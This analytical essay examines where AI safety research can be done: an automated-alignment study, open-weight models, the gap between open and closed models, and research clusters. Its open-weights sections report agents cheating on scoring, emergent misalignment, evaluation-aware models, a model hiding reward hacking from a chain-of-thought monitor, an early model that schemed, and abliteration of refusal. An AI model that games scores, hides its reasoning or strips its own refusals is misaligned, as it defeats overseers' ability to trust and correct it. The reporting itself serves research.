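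The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether agents could train small open-weight models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, four agents first surveyed existing research. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one H200. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

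The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

For example, if a model was honest 40% of the time before training and 91% after, the method would have closed 85% of the gap. The agents aimed to raise the geometric mean across three to five tests. This mean falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not score well by improving on only one test. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

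For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

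Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. Researchers at frontier labs might also have done better than the participants. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate because the agents worked only on problems that already had good tests. Some agents also cheated. The study excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a luckier score.

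Most of this work could have been done outside Anthropic. The code is public, anyone can download the small models, and Opus 4.8 is a commercial product. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960. Renting a machine with eight H200s for the same period costs about $2,300 at AWS's August rate. An outside group could repeat the experiment for roughly $3,300 per problem, or $33,000 for all ten, plus some extra for scoring. All ten would take about 3,800 GPU-hours, well within a single Gateway award in Britain.

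One part of the study did need internal access, because it used an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 and Anthropic doesn't publish its checkpoints. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for this checkpoint, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, against 72% for the released model. But the internal model was needed only as the subject of the experiment. The agent doing the research was slightly less capable than the model it was correcting.

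That could change if internal models pull further ahead of public ones. A lab could then give its safety team agents that outsiders couldn't buy for months. It could also let an outside team use them remotely.

Compute may become the tighter limit. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to appear only when a model works on a task for days, and agents would need many long runs to study them. If each of the 150 attempts used 120 GPUs for a day instead of one GPU for half an hour, the experiment would need 432,000 GPU-hours and cost about $2.6 million. A developer could easily set that much aside, but an outside group would need a major donor or one of the largest public awards.

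More agents and more compute may also produce more mistakes that nobody notices. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, containing an error that neither they nor their supervisors can see. The developer would then release the model with false confidence, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing problems with ready-made tests. For other problems, a lab would need people to examine the agents' reasoning as well as processors to run the agents. Some of those people could work outside the lab if it shared the research and gave them enough compute to repeat the important experiments.

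## Open-weight models as a substitute for access

The small models that Anthropic's agents repaired were open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify them. Such models are the obvious alternative for researchers whom the labs would never invite in. A student in Nairobi with a rented processor can do more with a downloaded model than most official evaluators can do with a closed one, although the downloaded model is not one of those that worry her most.

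### What a download allows

With her own copy of an open-weight model, the student can collect as many replies as she can pay for. The developer can't read her test questions, cut her off or replace the model halfway through her study. Sampling can also be much cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At developers' advertised prices, a hacking test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one run on the closed model cost as much as about 70 on the open one.

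She can also read and edit the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues gave a striking example in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which covered 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a list of numbers, *r*, that points in a "refusal direction". They then removed this direction from every activation *x* as the model ran:

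*x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂*

Here *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1, and *x · r̂* measures how much of *x* lies along it. After this edit, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding *r* instead made them refuse harmless ones. Anyone with the weights can make the first edit permanent, a technique known as abliteration.

Researchers can also fine-tune open-weight models without restriction. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service usually screen the training examples, which hinders researchers who want to make a model misbehave in order to study it.

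Other people can download the same open-weight model and repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company may retire a closed model at any time. They still have to match the original settings, including any prompts. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt supplied by its developer.

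### What outsiders have found with open weights

The best-known result began with a closed model, GPT-4o. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's remote fine-tuning service to train it on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, showed the same effect about 5% of the time.

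Researchers needed access to model weights to find out why this happens. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the effect stronger and simpler. They trained open models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, even seeing the effect in a model with half a billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they could produce it by adding a single "rank-1" adapter, the product of two lists of numbers, to one of the model's many weight matrices. In a second paper, the same group extracted a direction for misalignment from one such model and removed it from others trained on different bad advice, which eliminated most of their misaligned answers.

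This finding has held up on closed models, as far as anyone has checked. In June 2025, OpenAI examined GPT-4o's internals and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled much of the effect. That November, Anthropic reported something similar in a model that learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments after Anthropic taught it how such cheating works. Only the developers had the access needed to confirm the finding on these models.

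Evaluation awareness is another example. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a 49-billion-parameter Nvidia model to do something harmless during tests but not in real use, which was to add notes about data types to its Python code. They then edited its activations along a direction that separates tests from real use, and the model behaved as though it were in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had taken the direction from the model before this training, so an evaluator might not need to know in advance what a model is hiding. Anthropic had tried a similar edit on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it and found somewhat more misbehaviour in some tests. That suggests the method carries over to frontier models, though a habit that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to remove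 than one that arises by itself.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) addressed the weakness that abliteration exposes by testing whether a model would be safer if texts about biological weapons were left out of its training data. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on filtered data. The filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material over 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, far longer than earlier safeguards had lasted. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. OpenAI already used filters of this kind for GPT-4o, but an outsider can't test how much they contributed to its safety without a second GPT-4o trained on unfiltered data. Even for the open models, the experiment required control of the training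 data, which downloaded weights don't provide.

Developers also supply some of the tools. Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into features people can recognise. Training them for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, and Google DeepMind has published hundreds of them for its open Gemma models under the name Gemma Scope. An outside group can start from those, but it may have to train its own to study another company's model.

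All of this work used open-weight models in place of the labs' models, but some of it still had lab staff as advisers. Turner, Soligo and Hua did their research through the MATS training programme, and their supervisors worked at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Betley worked with Owain Evans's group in Berkeley. O'Brien's collaborators came from AISI in London and from EleutherAI, a research group that developed on the chat service Discord.

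### Testing a Beijing company's model from abroad

Downloadable weights also let governments test models from developers with whom they have no agreement. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, without using the company's service. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. None of the 31 publicly known attacks CAISI tried hijacked the model when it was working as an agent. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help during ten tasks that involved building a working exploit.

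CAISI had also tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month it came out. For the much larger Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) when the weights had not yet been released. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The contrast with GLM-5.2 shows that having the weights helps even a government agency test a model.

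By comparison, CAISI needed help from American companies to test their models properly. It used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards turned off, which only the developers could provide. Results from downloaded weights, though, may not apply to the service most customers use. CAISI warns that results from Z.ai's own interface may differ, especially on safeguards, since a company can add filters there that aren't in the weights.

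### Four months, seven months or more

How well an open model can substitute for a closed one depends partly on how far it trails the best closed models. Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months.

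The rule was lenient toward open models, because it counted one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated resamplings of the benchmark data. When an open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

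AISI's comparison covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and then simulated networks to attack. The hardest result to match was on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes somewhat larger figures from later in the year.

| Source and date | What it compared | Best open model | Lag |
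|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | Varies by day | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

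AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up, but by November 2026 it was doubtful that this would continue. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected a gap of up to nine months if current trends continued, because Chinese developers were finding it harder to rent advanced processors and to train on the outputs of American models.

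### Why months may understate the gap

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. On a private CAISI software benchmark, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, they scored 75.3 and 89.6. The gap may be smaller on the public benchmark because developers can tune a model to it, deliberately or not. But high scores also leave less room for a gap, and the two benchmarks involve different tasks.

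*How far behind are open models*, a forum post comparing several public and private benchmarks, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some researchers run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly and make the gap look larger. That can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Another complication, according to Interconnects, is that CAISI and Epoch AI both test coding with simple tools, unlike the more elaborate software that models learn to use in training.

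An average score can also hide a gap in the specific ability a safety researcher wants to study. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the model had to exploit 41 real security holes in part of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it earned 32% of the available points, while the leading American models averaged about 76%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best comparison models reached in 20 cases on average. Researchers who wanted to study how a model behaves when it has this ability had no open model to work with.

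Most hands-on research also uses models much smaller than the best open ones, because of the hardware that large models need. Tom's Hardware reports that on one widely used index, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 and the leading open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Qwen 3.8-27B, which is small enough for some people to run at home, scores 20. A group that experiments on a model that small is far behind the frontier, regardless of how far the best open model lags on average.

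The published gaps leave out unreleased models, since Epoch AI can include only models with enough public scores. If progress inside the labs is speeding up, as METR found at Anthropic, a four-month lag also covers more progress than it did a year ago.

Open models would still differ from closed ones even if they no longer lagged behind in capability. GLM-5.2 may match Opus 4.6 at hacking, but Z.ai trained it on different data and rewarded it for different things. If a researcher finds that GLM-5.2 lies under pressure, she has learned that models of this strength can do so, but she can't conclude that Opus 4.6 does.

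### What the file leaves out

Much of the evidence about how a model came to behave as it does is in the developer's records, not in the weights. Open weights don't necessarily come with the training data, as Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Developers also rarely publish the full set of tasks and scoring programs they used for reinforcement learning. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) describes an unusually extensive release for Kimi K3, but the technical report and important parts of the training infrastructure it included are not a record of the training run.

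An OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), shows why the training record matters. It describes a model that learned to cheat while training on programming tasks, for example by ending the program early so that the remaining tests never ran. A second model that read its chain of thought caught 95% of such cheating, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60%. The researchers then tried penalising the model for thinking about cheating. With enough training, it went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. If OpenAI had released the weights of that last model, an outsider reading its innocent-looking reasoning could not have told whether training had made the model honest or taught it to hide its cheating. She might have caught it cheating, but only the training record would have shown her that its reasoning had once been more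 open.

Access to earlier checkpoints can matter just as much. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic linked this to early versions being too willing to follow harmful instructions in general, which it traced partly to training examples it had left out by mistake. It said that later training had largely solved the problem. Someone with only the final weights could have tested whether the fix worked, but would not have known that earlier versions had the problem.

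The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and many checkpoints of its OLMo models, so anyone can trace when a behaviour appeared and which data might have caused it. But these models are much weaker than frontier models, and the institute trains them differently. They are useful for learning how training shapes behaviour in general, but not for finding out what went wrong in a particular training run at OpenAI.

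Weights also don't record how people used the model. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked from transcripts. A copy of the model could have helped them reproduce the attack, but it wouldn't have shown that the attack had happened.

### A supply that others control

A researcher who builds her career on open models depends on companies that can stop releasing them. Meta, once the main American supplier, offers its Muse Spark model only through an interface. The strongest open models now come from China, where developers are also becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent and Moonshot kept releasing models but reduced the models' ability to attack computer systems. That may be sensible, but it makes them less useful for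 studying how dangerous AI hacking could become.

The Chinese government may add limits of its own. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, these would cover the weights of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is large enough. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies at once, before the rules were final, which gives officials information about what they might later restrict. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI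 (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants the power to cut off exports more than it wants to use that power now.

If open-weight releases stopped tomorrow, work on general methods could continue for years because nobody can take back downloaded models, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month. Research that needs recent models would be affected first. Smaller American developers might fill part of the gap. Thinking Machines has already released a model that equals Qwen 3.8-27B on the index that Tom's Hardware cites.

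### The risks of releasing weights

Researchers value the permanence of open weights, but it is also the main objection to releasing them. The developer of a closed model can ban abusive customers, improve its filters or withdraw the model. AISI stresses that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, and that people can easily remove the remaining safeguards. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

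Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos answers that attackers adapt faster, since a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Abdullahi reported in August that Z.ai tried to reduce the danger by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. Z.ai also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights.

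The open-weight models that benefit safety research are largely different from the ones that create risk. The work on emergent misalignment, evaluation awareness and data filtering used models with 0.5 to 49 billion parameters, which are far less dangerous than the largest ones. The research value of these smaller models is therefore a weak argument for publishing the weights of a model that can break into a browser. A developer can let a few dozen researchers study such a model without publishing its weights.

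## What research clusters do for productivity

A researcher in Edinburgh with all the model access and compute she needs might still do better work in Berkeley, if being near many others in her field makes her more productive. Economists call this gain an agglomeration effect. They have looked for it for decades, mostly in manufacturing and patented technology, and one of their most influential recent estimates came into serious doubt in 2026.

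### Marshall's three reasons

In 1890 the British economist Alfred Marshall gave three reasons why firms in the same trade settle near one another, and economists still use them. A big local labour market makes it easier for employers to find specialists and for specialists to find another job. Many customers in one place can support suppliers that a lone firm could not. Ideas also spread locally. Marshall wrote that the mysteries of the trade are "as it were in the air", an idea that Murata and Nakajima (2026) test in *Marshall meets Bartik*.

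The benefits of sharing workers, suppliers and ideas all apply to AI safety, though not equally. The Bay Area has by far the deepest pool of people who have trained large models. It also has shared offices, and lawyers and recruiters who know the field, but the biggest purchase is usually compute, which costs about the same to rent from London as from California. A researcher in Berkeley may also hear about new ideas sooner than she would elsewhere.

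### Is it the place or the people?

Inventors in Silicon Valley produce more than inventors in most other places, but part of the difference may come from who moves there, as with researchers in Berkeley. Another factor, such as a state subsidy for biotechnology, could also raise both a cluster's size and its output.

Besides following the same people as they move, economists can look for a shock that changes a cluster for reasons unrelated to the people they study. They can also use an instrument, which is something that changes the cluster's size and can affect a person's output only through that change.

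*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) uses the collapse of Kodak to test whether inventors become less productive when the cluster around them shrinks. In 1996, Kodak employed about half the inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital cameras then destroyed the market for film, and by 2007 the number of Kodak inventors in the city had fallen from a peak of 1,254 to 204. Moretti looked at Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography. Between 1996 and 2007, their patent output fell by about 20% relative to that of inventors in other cities. The results were similar when he excluded likely suppliers to Kodak's industry, and in a simpler comparison he also excluded Xerox, another struggling local employer. This evidence comes from only one city, however, and other local problems may have contributed to the decline.

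He then turned to nearly 110,000 of America's most prolific inventors between 1971 and 2007. In simplified form, his model is

ln *y* = *e* × ln *S* + controls

where *y* is the number of patents an inventor produces in a year and *S* is the number of other inventors in the same city and field. The controls remove fixed differences between inventors and between firms, as well as anything that affects a whole city in a given year. The elasticity *e* came out at 0.066 in the working paper and 0.068 in the published version. A cluster 10% larger therefore goes with about 0.66% more patents per inventor.

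### The corrections of 2026

In July 2026, the American Economic Review printed a comment by the economist Michael Wiebe on Moretti's paper, which the journal had also published. Wiebe (2026) found two major problems. The first was in Moretti's test of whether inventors' output rose only after they moved to a larger cluster, which would count against the idea that large clusters simply attract people whose output is already rising. The model didn't use the change in cluster size that the move produced, and when Wiebe corrected this, he found no effect of moving. The second was in Moretti's main instrument, which was based on the growth of local firms' laboratories in other cities. Moretti calculated the yearly changes without first sorting the data by city, and the corrected estimates were not statistically significant.

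Inventors in larger clusters still produce more patents after all the controls, but there is now much less reason to think that the cluster is the cause. Wiebe doesn't claim to have shown that clusters have no effect, since errors in the data about who moved when could hide a real one. The post *Moretti replication published in AER* lists ten problems with the paper, but none is specifically about the Kodak comparison.

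Wiebe says in the post that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, hired him to do a small extension of Moretti's paper because it was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the foundation's housing policy grants. He advises readers not to change their minds much because of the paper.

Some of the smaller corrections matter more for a researcher deciding whether to move. Wiebe found that the link between cluster size and output was weak in the smallest quarter of clusters, with an elasticity of 0.019, and strong in the largest quarter, at 0.143. For the less prolific 90% of inventors, whom Moretti had left out of his main analysis, the elasticity was −0.035. Wiebe interprets this as crowding out, but it could also come from the data, which omit years when an inventor filed nothing. Less prolific inventors have many such years. Either way, most people who join a field are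 not stars, so a result that holds only for stars is a poor guide to what a typical newcomer will gain.

Wiebe also found that patents from larger clusters got fewer citations each, whereas Moretti had reported more, possibly because big firms in big clusters file many weak patents for use in lawsuits. Safety researchers don't do that, but they can write more papers without learning more.

Murata and Nakajima offer newer evidence in favour of clusters. They used differences in state income tax to predict where top inventors would move between 1977 and 2009, on the assumption that a tax rise in New Jersey affects inventors in California only by causing top inventors to move there. One additional top inventor increased the number of patents other local inventors produced by 6%. The gain was 4% among locals who neither worked for the newcomer's employer nor invented with her. This is some of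 the best evidence that being near top inventors can help people who work in other organisations.

However, the effect is unlikely to be this large everywhere. The average area in the study produced 86 patents a year, so 6% is about five more. Inventors around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, produced over 4,000 a year, and one newcomer cannot plausibly have added 260. The average probably reflects smaller places, where a star's arrival makes more difference. The study also measures an area's total patents, so some of the gain may come from more people inventing, not from each person inventing more. If the finding applies to AI safety at all, it supports sending an excellent researcher to Montreal at least as strongly as sending her to Berkeley.

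### Next door and across town

Older studies used patent citations to trace how ideas spread. In 1993, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson matched each patent that cited an earlier one with a patent from the same technology and period that did not. The citing patents were more likely to come from the same city as the original, which suggests that inventors knew more about work done nearby. Thompson and Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that the technology categories were too broad. When they used narrower categories, most of the local effect within the United States disappeared.

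Citations also can't show how the knowledge got from one inventor to another. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, used smartphone location data to find out whether people had met. They identified about 51,500 workers at firms with patents in and around Silicon Valley, and counted a meeting when workers from two firms were in the same place at the same time. Firms cited each other more if their workers met more often.

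People arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so a correlation between meetings and citations proves little by itself. Atkin and colleagues therefore predicted meetings between two firms from meetings between their neighbours. Suppose a chip designer's office is next to a shipping company, and a software firm's is next to a maker of medical devices. The shippers and the device makers have no professional reason to meet, but if they often end up in the same café, the chip designers and the programmers probably do too. From this variation alone, they estimated that a quarter fewer meetings would reduce citations between firms by about 8%. They also estimated that if a quarter of office workers stayed at home, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by 5.2%.

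These effects are modest for such a large change, and they are effects on citations, not discoveries. The data are from 2016 and 2017, in a place well known for people talking shop after work. Still, the study supports the common view in Berkeley that unplanned conversations are useful, at least for people who cross paths. Someone in Berkeley and an engineer in San Francisco may rarely do so on an ordinary workday.

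*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studied laboratories at the Jussieu university campus in Paris, which moved out as asbestos removal reached their buildings. They had little say in where they went, so some got new neighbours more or less at random. Sharing a location made two laboratories 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. Most of the effect came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other.

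All these laboratories were already at the same university in the same city, but many had still not found one another. Living in the right city therefore doesn't replace working in the right building. A shared office can put a newcomer next to people she would not have thought to contact, and this can happen in Prague or Seattle as well as in Berkeley if enough of the right people are there.

### Working together from a distance

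The newsletter What's New Under the Sun, which reviews research on innovation, concludes from Catalini's study and others that being close helps people start and consolidate a working relationship but matters much less afterwards. Conferences and visits can supply some of the early contact. A researcher might spend three months in Berkeley, find two collaborators and go home to Toronto. The Glasgow physicists similarly learned from the Moscow group how to measure sapphire in a few weeks of visits.

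The best-known evidence against remote teams is *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, in which Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) examined 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century. They measured how disruptive each was by how often later work cited it instead of the earlier work it built on. Teams spread across cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place. Members of the dispersed teams also did less conceptual work, such as coming up with ideas and designing studies, and more technical work, such as running experiments and analysing data.

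This is plausible, since thinking aloud is hard on a video call, but distance may not fully explain the result because nobody assigned these teams to work remotely. Scientists may form a distant team because a project needs an unusual instrument or a large dataset, and such projects may be less disruptive wherever people do them. Much of the data also comes from before good video calls and shared code. For AI safety, the division of tasks may be the more useful finding. A group that is still deciding what to study has more to gain from working in person than one that has already agreed on an experiment, which it can probably run from four cities.

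Some of the strongest evidence on scientists suggests that working near good colleagues doesn't make established researchers more productive. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities. Waldinger (2012) studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. He found no evidence that those who lost more or better colleagues published less, even when the lost colleagues had worked in the same specialism. In an earlier paper, however, he found that doctoral students in departments that lost eminent professors had worse careers. People learning to do research may therefore need good researchers nearby, even if established researchers don't.

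Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) found that after 112 star life scientists died unexpectedly, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended little on whether a co-author had worked in the same place as the star, but it was larger for those who had worked on similar subjects, a connection close to what network proximity means.

These studies don't flatly contradict the ones on inventors. Academic scientists publish their results and meet at conferences, so a professor in Göttingen could follow the best work in her field without working near the person who did it. Companies keep more of their findings private, which makes personal contact more valuable. AI safety is somewhere between the two. Most independent safety groups publish what they find, often within weeks, but the labs leave much of what they know unpublished.

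An organisation can also carry ideas between cities. Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024), in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, found that when innovation spread from one American cluster to another, it did so through firms with a presence in both, however far apart the clusters were. A safety group with staff in both Berkeley and London might therefore get some of the benefit of each without everyone having to move.

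### What a larger cluster would have to be worth

Suppose, despite the doubts, that Moretti's elasticity of 0.066 describes a real effect and applies to safety research. A researcher who moves to a cluster *n* times larger would multiply her output by *n*^0.066. Moving from a city with five safety researchers to one with 500 (*n* = 100) would raise her output by 36%.

The same figure gives a rough estimate of how much she raises other people's output. If average output in a hub of *n* people is proportional to *n^e*, one more person adds (1 + *e*) × *n^e* in total. She therefore raises the others' combined output by only *e*, or 6.6%, of her own. Her old city loses the same fraction when she leaves, so this effect cancels out of the comparison, and the move is worthwhile if the gain in her own output exceeds the extra cost.

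Say an organisation spends $200,000 a year on a researcher in a cheaper city. To live equally well in San Francisco, she has to pay another $2,000 a month in rent. If tax takes 40% of any extra pay, her employer must add $40,000 to cover it, or 20%. These are round numbers for illustration, and anyone can put in their own. The break-even point is where

*n^e* = 1.2, which gives *n* = 1.2^(1/*e*) ≈ 16

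The hub must therefore be about 16 times as large as the place she leaves. The Bay Area easily meets that threshold for someone coming from a city with five safety researchers, but not for someone coming from London. If the Bay Area had three times as many safety researchers as London, the move would raise her output by about 7.5%, at a 20% higher cost. If competition with the labs for staff added $100,000 to her pay instead of $40,000, the hub would have to be over 450 times as large.

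The answer depends heavily on the elasticity, as this table shows for the move to a cluster 100 times larger.

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Change in output | Extra cost that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.035 | Wiebe, less prolific inventors | −15% | None |
| 0 | No causal effect | 0% | $0 |
| 0.059 | Wiebe, star inventors, cleaned data | +31% | $62,000 |
| 0.066 | Moretti, star inventors, all fields | +36% | $71,000 |
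| 0.194 | Moretti, computer science only | +144% | $289,000 |

The computer science figure, which seems the most natural one to use for AI, comes from a model that doesn't control for changes in each city over time. That model gives a figure of 0.108 for all fields together, well above Moretti's main estimate. It also seems unlikely that moving to California would make someone two and a half times as productive.

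Including costs other than pay makes the move look better. If the researcher also uses $200,000 of compute a year, and compute costs the same everywhere, the additional $40,000 raises the total cost of her work by only 10%, and the hub needs to be just over four times as large to justify the move. Money also may not be what limits the field. A funder with more money than good applicants should care much more about her output than her rent, so any positive elasticity would favour the hub. A funder who could hire six people in Montreal for the price of five in Berkeley has more reason to weigh the extra cost against the gain in output.

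Clusters also have a drawback that the sum leaves out, because it measures output per person and not how much people's work differs. *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development*, a Brookings Institution commentary, accepts that clusters can make an industry more efficient. It still argues for spreading AI development, partly because systems built by similar people in a few rich cities may suit everyone else poorly. In the life sciences, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a star scientist died, scientists who had never worked with the star published more in the star's field, drew on different earlier work, and wrote an unusual number of highly cited papers. If Berkeley's leading researchers are wrong about something important, the field may benefit from people outside their social circle.

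### From patents to safety research

A company can own a patent and profit from it, but a safety result is often most useful when rivals copy it. Patent counts also miss some of the most valuable safety work, such as finding the error in a developer's argument that its model is safe, because it produces no new method. The studies do not cover the years since AI agents began to do much of the routine work of research, which could make good ideas more valuable and a large local workforce less valuable.

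Moretti measured clusters by the number of inventors in the same field, so the size of the relevant cluster depends on whether AI safety is its own field or part of AI. If it is its own field, the Bay Area cluster is a few hundred people, most of whom could move together to another city and keep the benefit. If it is part of AI, the cluster includes many thousands of engineers at the labs and elsewhere, and only the Bay Area has so many. The studies don't show which definition is right, but the case for being near the labs, rather than just near other safety researchers, depends on the second.

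There is some reason to doubt the second. Patents become public, so inventors give little away by discussing them with neighbours. Engineers at frontier labs have to keep their employers' secrets. They can still talk about published papers, tools and which problems seem worth working on, which may be very valuable, but this is a smaller benefit than the one Marshall had in mind.

Moretti's own figures also suggest that a single company has little effect on workers at other firms in a large cluster. He calculated that Microsoft raised the output of other firms' computer scientists in Seattle by about 8%, because it made up so much of the cluster. Hewlett-Packard raised the output of those in the Bay Area by 0.07%. He derived both figures from the elasticity that Wiebe questions, so their accuracy depends on that estimate.

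But a single company can start a cluster. Microsoft moved from Albuquerque to Seattle in 1979 because its founders wanted to be near their families, even though Albuquerque then had the more developed software industry. Seattle later became one of the largest software clusters in the country. This offers some encouragement to people who think safety work should follow the frontier, but Microsoft brought jobs with it and went on to hire thousands of people, while a dozen safety researchers would bring no jobs beyond their own.

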